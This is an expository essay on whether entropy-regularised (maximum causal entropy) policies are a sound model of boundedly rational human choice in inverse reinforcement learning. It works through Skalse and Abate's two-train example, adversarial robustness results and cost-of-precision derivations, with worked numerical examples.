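# Entropy Regularisation as a Model of Human Choice: The Argument That Bounded Agents Avoid Strategies Sensitive to Mistakes

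## The argument and the concepts it uses

Entropy regularisation models people as maximising reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Machine learning researchers use it mainly to infer what people want from what they do. Few people would say they try to be unpredictable when they commute to work, so anyone who uses the model needs to explain what the bonus represents.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a traveller who can get from A to B on a direct train or by a route with several connections. The second route is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection, but slower if they miss one. An optimal agent might still take it, but Skalse and Abate suggest that a person with ordinary limits may be more likely to take the direct train. They think the entropy bonus "roughly captures" the reasoning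 behind that choice.

The route with connections is a mistake-sensitive strategy, meaning a plan that is best if the traveller carries it out exactly but much worse if they take one wrong action.

### Bounded rationality

Bounded rationality, a term used in economics and psychology, here means choosing with limited time, memory, information or computing power. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who wanted to replace "economic man" with an agent whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity that real organisms have (*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, 1955). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes economic man as knowing every option, foreseeing every consequence and being able to solve any optimisation problem that results.

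Simon's agents look for an acceptable option instead of working out the best one. A man selling his house, for example, decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and judges each offer against that figure. A chess player in the middle game faces about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves. Simon tried two such positions and found that he needed to examine fewer than 100 continuations if he looked only for clearly winning ones.

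Each of these characters simplifies the problem and then makes a definite choice rather than tossing a coin. In standard expected utility theory they have no reason to toss one, because randomising can never improve on the best deterministic choice, as Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) note in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. So a reward for randomness does not follow just from the idea that people have limits. It needs a separate argument, and the example of the two trains is an attempt to provide one.

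### Policies, reward and entropy

Skalse and Abate work with Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of step-by-step choice. A state is the situation at a given moment, such as "on platform 3 at 8.40". An action is something the traveller can do there, such as boarding the waiting train or walking to another platform. An action can lead to different next states, each with some probability, since a train may run late. The reward is a number attached to each step, such as minus one for every minute of travel. The traveller cares about the total reward, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

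A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. For example, one line of a policy might be "On platform 3 at 8.40, board with probability 0.9 and walk away with probability 0.1." An optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward.

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable such a line is. If p(a) is the probability of action a, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

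with natural logarithms. A traveller who is certain to board has an entropy of 0. The one who wanders off a tenth of the time has an entropy of about 0.33, and one who decides by tossing a coin has 0.69, the most that two actions allow. Four equally likely actions give 1.39, so entropy can also rise with the number of things there are to do.

### Two models of a fallible chooser

Skalse and Abate need a model of fallible choice because their subject is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the attempt to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. That inference requires an assumption about how behaviour depends on preferences, called a behavioural model. Joar Skalse defines it in the 2025 post *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a function from reward functions to policies. Most IRL algorithms assume that the person acts optimally, follows a Boltzmann-rational policy,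 or follows a maximum causal entropy (MCE) policy.

The second and third both use the softmax function, which turns the values of actions into probabilities. It gives an action worth Q a probability proportional to exp(βQ). Here β measures how closely choice follows reward, and α = 1/β is the temperature, so a higher α means more random choice. (Skalse and Abate call β the temperature.) For example, if a walker reaches a fork where the good path is worth 2 and the bad path 0, the walker takes the good path almost always when α = 1/3, 88% of the time when α = 1, and 62% of the time when α = 4.

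What separates the two models is the value that goes into the softmax. A Boltzmann-rational policy is

π(a|s) = exp(β Q∗(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q∗(s,b))

where

Q∗(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ max_b Q∗(s′,b) ]

and E averages over the possible next states s′. The "max" is the thing to notice. Q∗ is the total reward an agent can expect from taking action a now and acting optimally from the next step on. A Boltzmann-rational agent may slip at this step and is just as apt to slip at the next one, yet it weighs its options as though no further slip will follow.

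An MCE policy is the one that maximises reward plus α times entropy, summed over every step:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(sₜ)) ) ]

The solution is a softmax again, this time over "soft" values:

π(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s,b)/α)

Q_soft(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + γ V_soft(s′) ]

V_soft(s) = α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s,b)/α)

V_soft, the soft value of a state, replaces the earlier maximum. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) point out in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* that restoring the maximum turns the procedure into the ordinary algorithm for optimal control.

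The logarithm equals the average value of the available actions, weighted by the agent's own probabilities of taking them, plus α times the entropy of those probabilities. At the walker's fork with α = 1, going right 88% of the time gives an average value of 1.76 and an entropy of 0.37, so the soft value is 2.13. A Boltzmann-rational walker who has not yet reached the fork values it at 2, the value of the good path. An MCE walker lowers this to 1.76 to account for its own future mistakes, then adds 0.37 for the randomness.

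This is the only difference between the models, so they give identical probabilities at the last step, when nothing is still to come. At earlier steps they can differ sharply. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which three equally good paths lead from A to B. Path 3 is separate from the start, while paths 1 and 2 share a first stretch and then divide. A Boltzmann-rational agent sees two equally good first moves and splits evenly between them, then splits evenly again at the fork, so it takes path 3 50% of the time and paths 1 and 2 25% of the time each. An MCE agent takes each path a third of the time, because the fork carries an entropy bonus of α log 2 that makes the shared stretch the more attractive first move.

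If path 3 is better than the others by 0.3, with α = 1 and no discounting, the Boltzmann-rational agent takes it 57% of the time and the MCE agent only 40%. An MCE agent may not give the best action the highest probability, as a Boltzmann-rational agent always does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the paper that Skalse's post summarises, notes that MCE policies may take suboptimal actions with high probability.

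### The argument in steps

Skalse and Abate make their case for the MCE policy in a single sentence and a footnote. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Boundedly rational people slip: they sometimes take an action other than the one they intended, or would choose on full reflection.
2. They therefore tend not to adopt mistake-sensitive strategies.
3. Entropy regularisation favours strategies that stay good when actions vary.
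4. So the MCE policy is a plausible model of boundedly rational people.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first step. It is the reason Skalse and Abate themselves give for doubting that people act optimally.

The "therefore" in the second step needs a further assumption, because slipping does not by itself make anyone cautious. A Boltzmann-rational agent slips all the time but plans as though it never will again. To become cautious, a person has to foresee their slips, have learned from earlier ones, or follow a rule of thumb that happens to have the same effect. People may well do one of these things, but that is a claim about psychology, and experiments can provide evidence on it.

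The third step is mathematical. An agent that earns a bonus for varied behaviour has a reason to be in places where varied behaviour does little harm, and a calculation can settle whether that reason is strong enough to change the agent's route. Even if all three steps hold, the conclusion is fairly weak. People and MCE agents would both tend to avoid fragile plans, but the strength of that tendency might differ greatly between them.

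Skalse and Abate claim no more than this. They call the argument "one way" to justify the model, and write that a bounded agent is "presumably" less likely to choose a fragile strategy and that the bonus "may" make the model plausible. Their theorems concern what happens to inferred preferences when the behavioural model is wrong, and none of them depends on the example of the two trains. They study the MCE policy because many IRL algorithms already use it.

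### Slips and late trains

The footnote does not specify why the traveller misses the connection, and the reason matters. Say the direct train takes 60 minutes, and the other route takes 50 if the connection works and 80 if it fails. Suppose first that the traveller makes no mistakes and that connections fail only because trains run late. If they fail on one day in five, the second route averages 56 minutes and an optimal agent takes it. If they fail on half of all days, it averages 65 minutes and an optimal agent takes the direct train.

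So an agent with no cognitive limits can avoid the fragile route, because Q∗ averages over next states and already accounts for late trains. This is true for both optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents. The argument therefore has to be about connections that people miss through their own mistakes, such as misreading the departures board or getting off a stop too early. An optimal agent never makes these mistakes and has no reason to allow for them.

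An observer may find it hard to tell the cases apart. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) lists three sources of uncertainty in observed behaviour: the agent may know things that the observer doesn't, the agent's way of deciding may be random, and chance may affect the outcome. A slip is an example of random decision-making. A traveller who lets a train go because she has heard that a better one is coming is acting on knowledge the observer lacks, though on the platform she looks like someone who has made a mistake.

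The word "causal" in the model's name refers to the same boundary between the agent and the world. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define causal entropy as the sum of the unpredictability of the agent's action at each step, given what the agent knows by then. It leaves out the unpredictability of the environment. They explain that if the bonus covered the randomness of the entire journey, the agent would be biased towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The traveller would then have a reason to pick an unreliable train because it is unreliable, which a model of cautious people should not predict.

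### An older model with other defences

The model is much older than the argument about trains. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues wanted to learn the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces. Many probability distributions over routes fit the drivers' average use of motorways, side streets, left turns and so on, so they chose the one with the highest entropy because it shows no preferences beyond those the data require. On trips held back for testing, the route their model rated most likely matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for a Boltzmann-rational model. The gain is statistically significant but small, and their case for the model did not depend on how drivers cope with their own mistakes.

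The 2008 method handled chance outcomes only approximately. Ziebart and colleagues dealt with them properly in 2010 by introducing causal entropy, which they defended on similar grounds. When several distributions fit the data, they choose the "least committed" one, and they prove that this choice minimises the worst-case loss for someone predicting the agent's actions. Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (December 2010), repeats the point that the model should match what is known about the behaviour and otherwise be "as uncertain as possible".

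Later work appealed to bounded rationality. In *Reward Advancement*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2019) fitted MCE policies to six months of public transport data from Shenzhen, on the grounds that human decisions are probabilistic and suboptimal. Gleave and Toyer value the entropy bonus because it lets an algorithm treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Both are reasons to expect noise in behaviour, whereas Skalse and Abate give a reason to expect a particular kind of plan. Their claim is more specific and therefore easier to get wrong.

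The argument relies on one of several readings of the entropy term. On the view Ziebart started from, entropy describes the observer's ignorance, not anything in the traveller's head. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still justifies the method as giving "the least biased explanation of the data". On a second reading, the term represents the effort that precise choice requires. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) accordingly presents the Boltzmann policy as the best available to an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has limited energy for finding out which are good. A third reading treats the term as protection against the possibility that the world differs from the agent's picture of it, and Ortega and colleagues use closely related mathematics to represent that kind of uncertainty.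 The entropy bonus can also be read as something people want, such as variety or the freedom to choose. Another option is to model errors without an entropy bonus, with a traveller who knows roughly how often they go wrong and picks the route with the best average outcome after accounting for those errors.

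## The case that entropy regularisation makes a strategy robust

The third step of the argument was that entropy regularisation favours strategies that stay good when actions vary. The best formal support for this comes from game theory. An agent that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus chooses exactly as it would if an adversary could see its probabilities and then change its payoffs to hurt it. Such an adversary can more easily hurt a predictable agent, so the agent has a reason to spread its choices.

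### A game against an imaginary adversary

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, proved this for a single decision. They begin with a close relative of the entropy bonus called the KL penalty, which charges the agent for departing from a reference policy p₀. The reference policy is whatever the agent would do before thinking about the payoffs. If R(a) is the reward for action a, the agent chooses probabilities p(a) to maximise

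Σ p(a) R(a) − α Σ p(a) log[ p(a) / p₀(a) ]

When the reference policy gives all n actions the same probability, the penalty equals α log n − αH. The objective is then reward plus αH minus the constant α log n, which does not change the optimal probabilities.

Now add the adversary. The agent commits to its probabilities, and the adversary then attaches a cost C(a) to each action. (A negative cost is a subsidy.) The adversary has to pay for the costs it imposes, at a price that rises exponentially. The agent tries to maximise the following sum and the adversary tries to minimise it:

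Σ p(a) [R(a) − C(a)] + α Σ p₀(a) [exp(C(a)/α) − 1]

To find the adversary's best reply, differentiate with respect to C(a) and set the result to zero. This gives p₀(a) exp(C(a)/α) = p(a), or

C∗(a) = α log[ p(a) / p₀(a) ]

With a uniform reference policy, the largest cost therefore falls on the most probable action. (Ortega and Lee scale the penalty on the adversary differently, which adds the same amount to every cost.) If we put C∗ back into the sum, the second part disappears because p and p₀ both add up to 1, leaving the agent's original objective. So the KL penalty equals the amount a best-responding adversary would take from the agent.

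The agent's best probabilities are again a softmax, p(a) = p₀(a) exp(R(a)/α)/Z, where Z makes them add up to 1. The adversary then subtracts R(a) − α log Z from the reward for action a, which leaves α log Z for every action. The rewards are equal because the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If one action still had a higher reward than the others, the agent would gain by taking it more often.

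If two options are worth 10 and 0 and α = 10, the softmax chooses them with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27. The adversary then subtracts 3.8 from the first option and adds 6.2 to the second, leaving both worth 6.2. An agent that always took the first option would lose 6.9 and keep only 3.1, while one that tossed a coin would lose nothing but average only 5. The softmax mixture has the highest worst-case value of any strategy.

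The temperature α sets the adversary's strength. With two options and a uniform reference policy, the adversary can lower the reward of either option by at most α log 2, which is 6.9 when α = 10 and 0.7 when α = 1. As α approaches zero, so does this limit, and the agent takes the better option.

Others had connected entropy with games before Ortega and Lee. Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid linked maximum entropy to robust decision-making in 2004, and Ziebart and colleagues applied causal entropy to games with several players in 2011. Ziebart and colleagues had also proved a worst-case guarantee in 2010, but it protects someone predicting the agent's actions, whereas Ortega and Lee's guarantee protects the agent.

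### From one decision to a whole journey

Ortega and Lee treat a sequence of actions as one decision, in which the agent picks a complete plan at the start. They acknowledge that this hides the structure of the individual steps, and a traveller would slip during one of those steps.

In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine (2019) define a "robust-reward" problem. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward when the reward function is the worst one for that policy in a given set. Their intuition comes from rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock will lose to anyone who notices. They show that maximising reward plus entropy is equivalent to a problem of this kind.

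Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, restate the result as a theorem. For any policy that gives every action some probability, expected reward plus entropy equals the lowest expected total reward the policy can receive under a particular set of alternative reward functions. An adversary choosing from this set sees the policy first, so it can concentrate on the states and actions the agent visits most. They describe the proof as a simple extension of earlier work by Grünwald and Dawid and by Ziebart and colleagues.

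This version uses the plain entropy bonus, without the constant α log n that the KL penalty subtracts. In the example with two options, the adversary's costs become −3.1 and −13.1, so it raises both rewards, and both options end up worth 13.1. It can hurt the agent only by giving the smaller increase to the option the agent prefers. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that with Shannon entropy the adversary can never lower a reward. A guarantee that covers only improvements is not what most people mean by robustness. Brekelmans and colleagues recommend measuring from a uniform reference policy instead, which lets the adversary lower some rewards as long as it raises others.

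The two papers also disagree about the effect of the temperature α. Eysenbach and Levine find, to their own surprise, that a higher α shrinks the set of reward functions covered by the guarantee. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this to the missing reference policy, and show that the set grows with α once that policy is included. Their version seems better because, unlike the version with the plain entropy bonus, it includes the agent's original rewards among those the agent is robust to.

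The correction doesn't change the policy when every state offers the same number of actions. (When the number varies, the plain bonus also attracts the agent to states with more actions.) But it makes it easier to see how the mathematics supports the argument about trains. Suppose that a traveller with α = 10 can go to one of two junctions. At the first, the right move is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. At the second, the right move is worth 10 and the wrong one 9. An optimal agent values both junctions at 10, and so does a Boltzmann-rational one. With the KL penalty, the first junction is worth 6.2 and the second 9.5. The plain bonus raises both values by the same amount, so the gap is still 3.3. Other things being equal, then, an entropy-regularised agent prefers the junction where a wrong move does less harm, which is what the third step of the argument relies on.

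Brekelmans and colleagues also computed the adversary's choices in a small grid world, where an agent earned 5 for picking up a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for moving to the goal and raised the reward for moving towards the water. With strong regularisation, the agent could withstand large changes of this sort, but its guaranteed total reward was lower. With weak regularisation, it behaved almost like an ordinary optimal agent.

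### When the world works differently

Travellers are more familiar with changes in what their actions lead to, such as a new obstacle or a door that sticks, than with changes in rewards. The main theorem in Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 paper is about these changes in outcomes, which they call changes in the dynamics.

The theorem gives a lower bound on how well a policy will do when an adversary alters the dynamics, as long as the total change stays within a limit. The adversary can make large changes in a few places or small changes in many. The limit is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the journey, so the guarantee covers larger changes when the policy is more random.

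The guarantee has a condition attached, though. To do well on a reward r under altered dynamics, the agent has to maximise entropy together with a different, "pessimistic" reward:

(1/T) log r(s, a) + H(next state | s, a)

Here T is the number of steps, and r must be positive for the logarithm to be defined. The logarithm counts a drop from 10 to 1 as heavily as a drop from 100 to 10, so very low payoffs weigh more than they would in a simple sum, which makes the agent more cautious. Some of the caution in this theorem therefore comes from the changed reward and not from the entropy bonus.

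The second term is more awkward for the argument about trains. It rewards the agent for taking actions with unpredictable outcomes, on the grounds that an adversary will find them harder to exploit. This brings back the bias towards risky outcomes that causal entropy avoids. If the outcomes of all actions are equally random, the term is constant and the agent can ignore it. But an unreliable connection has more random outcomes than a reliable direct train, so the term favours the connection.

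Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the pessimistic reward is hard to calculate without a good model of the environment, and that their set of altered dynamics differs from the sets usually studied in robust control. An agent might therefore be robust in their sense but not in the usual one. They also stress that robustness appears only when the weight on entropy is fairly large.

### Tests on robots and chaotic systems

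Eysenbach and Levine's best-known test uses a simulated robot arm that pushes a puck to a goal. They used the same code to train one policy with an entropy weight of 0.01 and another with 0.00001. Neither policy met obstacles in training. They then put three blocks, each 3 cm wide, between the puck and the goal, and ran each policy for 100 episodes of 100 steps. The policy with the larger weight had learned many routes and often got round the blocks, while the other had learned a single route and nearly always hit them.

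In a second test, the arm had to put a peg in a hole, and a search procedure looked for the shift in the hole's position that would do the most damage. Both kinds of policy succeeded almost every time when the shift was small. At shifts of 1.5 and 2 cm, only the entropy-regularised policy still worked, and with larger shifts neither did. In a third test, the experimenters knocked the puck sideways after 20 steps. Every policy succeeded without a knock, but only the one with the largest entropy weight succeeded after the bigger knocks.

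These results support the theorem, but the robot succeeds by using many routes, some of which happen to avoid the blocks, rather than by finding one safe route and keeping to it. That helps if the aim is to succeed on a fair share of attempts in a world that has changed. It is little help to a commuter who wants to get to work today, because the route they happen to take may be blocked.

One of Eysenbach and Levine's smaller experiments is closer to the problem of fragile plans. An agent had to cross a flat area to reach a goal, with a large penalty for entering certain red regions. The entropy-regularised agent acted with little randomness near the red regions and became more random once it was past them. Eysenbach and Levine compared it with an ordinary agent to which they had added a fixed amount of noise. When a new obstacle appeared, the noisy agent sometimes got round it, but only by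 straying into the red regions. So the entropy-regularised agent responded to the danger by acting carefully near it, without having to stay away. People may not have this control over their mistakes, since someone who misreads departures boards may not be able to stop doing so just because the next connection is important.

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) come nearer to that sort of mistake in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, because they disturb what the agent sees. They trained policies to control two chaotic systems. One was the Lorenz system, a set of three equations from weather research, and the other was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts among other things. They trained ten policies at each of five entropy settings, then added random errors to the observations and measured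 how much performance fell. More entropy reduced the loss in performance across the whole range of settings in one system, but only up to a point in the other.

An agent that acts on a false observation is much like a traveller who has misread the board, so this experiment is the most relevant one, and it gives the argument some support. It is less clear why the entropy bonus helped. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues suspect that it leads training to "flat" solutions, where small changes to the neural network's weights do little harm. If they are right, the robustness is partly a by-product of how engineers train neural networks, and it is weaker evidence about people choosing between two trains.

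### Whose mistakes?

The theorems show that an agent is protected against changes in the world, whereas the argument about trains is about the agent's own mistakes. In Ortega and Lee's game, the agent deliberately takes the option worth 0 27% of the time as a hedge. This isn't a mistake, because once the adversary has set its costs, that option is worth as much as the other. A traveller who gets off a stop too early isn't hedging against anything and will wish they had stayed on.

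The adversary also penalises an action based only on its probability and the reference policy, regardless of how easily the plan can go wrong. If a traveller treats each route as a single option and uses both equally often, the direct train receives the same penalty as the route with connections. Fragility matters only when the model includes the later junctions where the traveller might go wrong, as in the two-junction example above.

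A defender of the argument could try treating slips as changes in the world. If a traveller means to board but walks away one time in ten, we can describe this as a world in which trying to board fails one time in ten. Eysenbach and Levine's theorem about dynamics would then apply if the change fits within the adversary's budget. But the agent would still need the pessimistic reward, and its strategy would be suited to the most damaging pattern of slips rather than to the slips it is likely to make.

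In 2019, Chen Tessler and colleagues designed two methods that prepare agents for something like slips by having a second player interfere with their actions during training. Eysenbach and Levine compared these methods with entropy regularisation and found that a large entropy weight did at least as well. However, they changed the masses of objects in the simulation, not the agent's actions, so it remains open which method copes better with slips.

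Ortega and Lee suggest another way to connect the adversary with human limits, writing on their poster for the paper that random policies guard against unexpected costs that can arise "when planning is constrained". A traveller who has had no time to check the timetable may well misjudge how good each route is. This is a sensible reason for caution, but not in itself a reason to choose at random. If the estimates are equally uncertain and have no bias, the route that looks best is still the best choice on average. Randomising helps only if the traveller cares about the worst case, or if something responds to their habits, as a goalkeeper does to a penalty taker's. Railway operators have no reason to track which train one commuter takes.

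### Robust without being random

The traveller in the original example takes the direct train because little can go wrong on it. If they take it every day, their choice of route is completely predictable, with an entropy of zero, but it is just as robust.

An entropy-regularised traveller favours the robust route but keeps going back to the fragile one, which the cautious traveller in Skalse and Abate's story has no reason to do. Suppose that the robust route, a direct train, takes 60 minutes, that the fragile route averages 65 once we count the traveller's own mistakes, and that α is 10 minutes. If we treat each route as a single option, the model predicts that the traveller will take the direct train 62% of the time and the fragile route 38%.

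Braun and Ortega (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality*, bound the expected payoff an agent can lose through this randomness. An agent is ε-optimal if its expected payoff is within ε of the best available. They prove that an agent with a KL penalty and a uniform reference policy over M options is ε-optimal with ε = α log M. For the options worth 10 and 0 at α = 10, the bound is 6.9 and the actual loss is 2.7.

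They then consider an adversary that can delete any options it likes, as long as one remains, after the agent has set its probabilities. The agent chooses among the rest in the same proportions as before, and the same bound holds, measured against the best option left. Suppose three trains are worth 10, 8 and 0, and α = 2. The agent takes the first 73% of the time, the second 27%, and the third hardly ever. If the railway cancels the first train, the agent takes the second 98% of the time and averages 7.9 out of a possible 8. An agent that had put all its probability on the first train would have no rule for choosing between the other two.

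But a single traveller can deal with a cancelled train by ranking the trains and taking the best one that is running. This earns 10 when the first train runs and 8 when it doesn't, so it gives the same protection as randomising without giving up any payoff. Braun and Ortega's result makes most sense for someone, such as an investor, who has to divide resources between options in advance and cannot move them later.

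### Can a limited agent gain by randomising?

The claim that randomising never helps assumes an agent with no limits, so it may not hold for a bounded agent. The philosopher Thomas Icard defends this view in *Why Be Random?* (2021), where the relevant limit is memory.

An example from Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 paper shows how this could work. Someone has hidden a cookie in one of two jars. Suppose it is in the left jar with probability 0.8, and the searcher cannot remember which jars they have tried. If they always look in the left jar, they have a 20% chance of never finding the cookie. If they look left with probability q each time, the expected number of looks is 0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q). This reaches its minimum of 1.8 when q is two-thirds.

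Eysenbach and Levine prove the general rule for an agent that repeats the same policy until it hits an unknown target. The agent should choose each possibility with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that that possibility is the target. An entropy-regularised agent with α = 1 does this if the reward for each possibility is half the logarithm of that chance. So in some problems, the entropy-regularised policy is exactly right for an agent that forgets its earlier attempts.

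Randomising helps only if the searcher forgets earlier looks. A searcher who remembers can try the left jar and then the right one, which takes only 1.2 looks on average without any randomness. Eysenbach and Levine also mention a doctor who tries one treatment after another until the patient recovers, but a doctor who keeps notes would not prescribe a drug that had already failed. Their reward is also unusual because it encodes how likely each possibility is to be the target, not how much anyone would value it. Limited memory can justify some random behaviour, but it doesn't give the traveller a reason to mix routes as a precaution against misreading the board.

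Some evidence points the other way. Eysenbach and Levine link their theory to probability matching, which means choosing options in proportion to their rewards instead of always choosing the best. They cite a comparison in which Yale students nearly always matched, while rats almost always chose the better option. Older children and adults also match more often than young children do. If people randomised to make up for limited abilities, we would expect rats and young children to do it more.

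## The case that entropy regularisation measures the cost of precision

A traveller has little reason to want randomness, but reducing it takes effort, such as checking the departures board twice, counting the stops and learning the way between platforms. At some point, the effort of taking more care outweighs the harm of the mistake it would prevent. On this view, the entropy term measures that effort. A bounded agent is only as precise as the stakes justify and accepts the remaining mistakes. People "may endure randomness when it is not worth eliminating", according to *Resource-rational decision making* (Bhui, Lai and Gershman, 2021), a review of work that treats human decisions as the best available under cognitive limits.

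### Buying precision

The KL penalty from the previous section expresses this idea directly. With π₀ for the reference policy (called p₀ there) and u(a) for the value of action a, the agent again chooses π to maximise

Σ π(a) u(a) − α Σ π(a) log[ π(a) / π₀(a) ]

The second term is now the cost of precision. To find the best policy, add a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, then differentiate with respect to π(a):

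u(a) − α log[ π(a) / π₀(a) ] − α − λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(u(a)/α)

This is a softmax tilted towards the actions that the agent already favours. Take the walker at the fork, with a good path worth 2, a bad path worth 0 and α = 1, and suppose that the reference policy is to toss a coin. The walker could aim for any level of accuracy:

| Chance of taking the good path | Average value | Cost of precision | Net value |
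|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 0.13 | 1.37 |
| 88% | 1.76 | 0.33 | 1.43 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 0.49 | 1.41 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 |

The walker does best by taking the good path 88% of the time, the softmax probability. One more percentage point of accuracy would raise the expected reward by 0.02 and the cost of precision by slightly more. If the good path were worth 6, the walker would take it 99.8% of the time, and if only 0.5, 62% of the time.

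The bottom row of the table is an instance of a general formula. If the agent settles on action a outright, the penalty becomes

α log(1/π₀(a))

The penalty for taking an action with certainty is 0.69α if it was one of two equally likely actions, 2.3α if it was one of ten, and only 0.01α if the agent would have taken it 99% of the time anyway. The penalty for perfect precision is therefore finite, which limits how heavily this view can penalise a risky plan.

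### Why the cost might be logarithmic

Effort could follow many other formulas. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the cost of bringing about an event. First, the cost is a number that depends only on the event's prior probability p. Second, costs add up, so doing something in two stages costs the same as doing it in one. Third, less probable events cost more. Only α log(1/p) satisfies all three assumptions.

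The physical picture is a single gas molecule in a box. Pushing it with a piston into a fraction p of the volume takes work proportional to log(1/p). Turning a coin face up, closing a door or pointing a train north can fix the same amount of information but take a different amount of work, and α is the work required per unit of information. The argument therefore determines the form of the cost but not its scale. It also relies heavily on the assumption that the cost of an action depends only on its prior probability. Threading a needle may be as improbable beforehand as pressing an unfamiliar button, but it needs a much steadier hand.

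Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure by which a limited agent could make softmax choices. The agent draws an option at random from the reference policy and accepts it with probability exp((u − u∗)/α), where u∗ is the best value it could hope for. If it rejects the option, it draws again. The walker accepts the good path whenever it comes up and the bad path 14% of the time, so it takes the good path 88% of the time, after an average of 1.8 draws. With a lower α, the walker accepts the bad path less often and needs more draws on average. This is close to Simon's house seller, who waits for an acceptable offer, except that the standard of acceptability is slightly random. The procedure also explains where the randomness comes from, since the choice depends on which options happen to come to mind.

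### Habits and the size of the menu

With a uniform reference policy over n options, the KL penalty differs from the plain entropy bonus only by the constant α log n, which doesn't affect a single choice. Over a sequence of choices where the number of options varies, the total subtracted can depend on the path taken, so the two models can predict different choices.

For example, an MCE agent takes each of the three equally good paths from A to B a third of the time because of the bonus at the fork between paths 1 and 2. With a KL penalty and a uniform reference policy, an agent that chooses between those two paths with equal probability gets no penalty and no bonus. It therefore takes path 3 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, as a Boltzmann-rational agent does.

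With α at 10 minutes, the plain bonus would lead a traveller to take a detour of nearly 14 minutes to reach a station with four equally good exits instead of one. This makes no sense if the bonus represents saved effort, because leaving either station requires no care. The cost of precision is therefore a reason to use the KL penalty, and it supports the MCE policy only where the KL penalty gives the same policy, for example when every route offers the same number of options at each step.

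A uniform reference policy can also penalise an agent for ruling out actions it never needs to consider. If the goal lies north or east of every square on a map, for example, the agent is penalised each time it rules out going south or west. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021) make this criticism of earlier work in *A space of goals* and instead take the reference policy from the agent's own behaviour.

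Someone who fits a model with a plain entropy bonus to an agent with habits will mistake part of the habit for a preference. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, start with an entropy term and treat the agent's existing tendencies as utilities it already has. In the notation used here, a KL penalty is equivalent to a plain entropy bonus with α log π₀(a) added to the value of each action.

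### What the agent pays for

Researchers in several fields derived this mathematics separately, and they disagree about what the cost represents. In game theory, it is the cost of carrying out a decision carefully. Reinhard Selten had introduced the "trembling hand" model, in which players have a small chance of making any move by mistake. In the 1980s Eric van Damme let players reduce that chance by incurring what he called a control cost. They then make damaging mistakes less often than harmless ones.

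*Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000; revised 2002) extends this idea. Its decision-maker knows which outcome they want but must make an effort to avoid mistakes in bringing it about, and the effort counts against the benefit. The paper gives axioms for a family of effort costs, one of which produces the softmax. This version also adjusts for the number of options, so it belongs with the KL penalty rather than the plain bonus. It fits the argument about trains most closely, because the mistakes are slips in the ordinary sense.

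Ortega and Braun's thermodynamic account is more abstract. The agent incurs a cost for departing from its earlier behaviour, and that cost could stand for time, computation or any other resource. Their example is an antelope that has to pick an escape route before it can work out which one is best.

In the economic theory of rational inattention, people pay for information about the world. They choose how much to learn before acting, and the usual price is α per unit of mutual information, which measures how closely actions depend on circumstances:

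I(S;A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log[ π(a|s) / P(a) ]

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, and P(a) is how often the agent takes action a across all states. This is an average KL penalty with P(a) as the reference policy. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that an agent subject to this penalty follows the tilted softmax. In this model, the traveller misses a train because they didn't check the timetable, though they may have taken exactly the action they intended.

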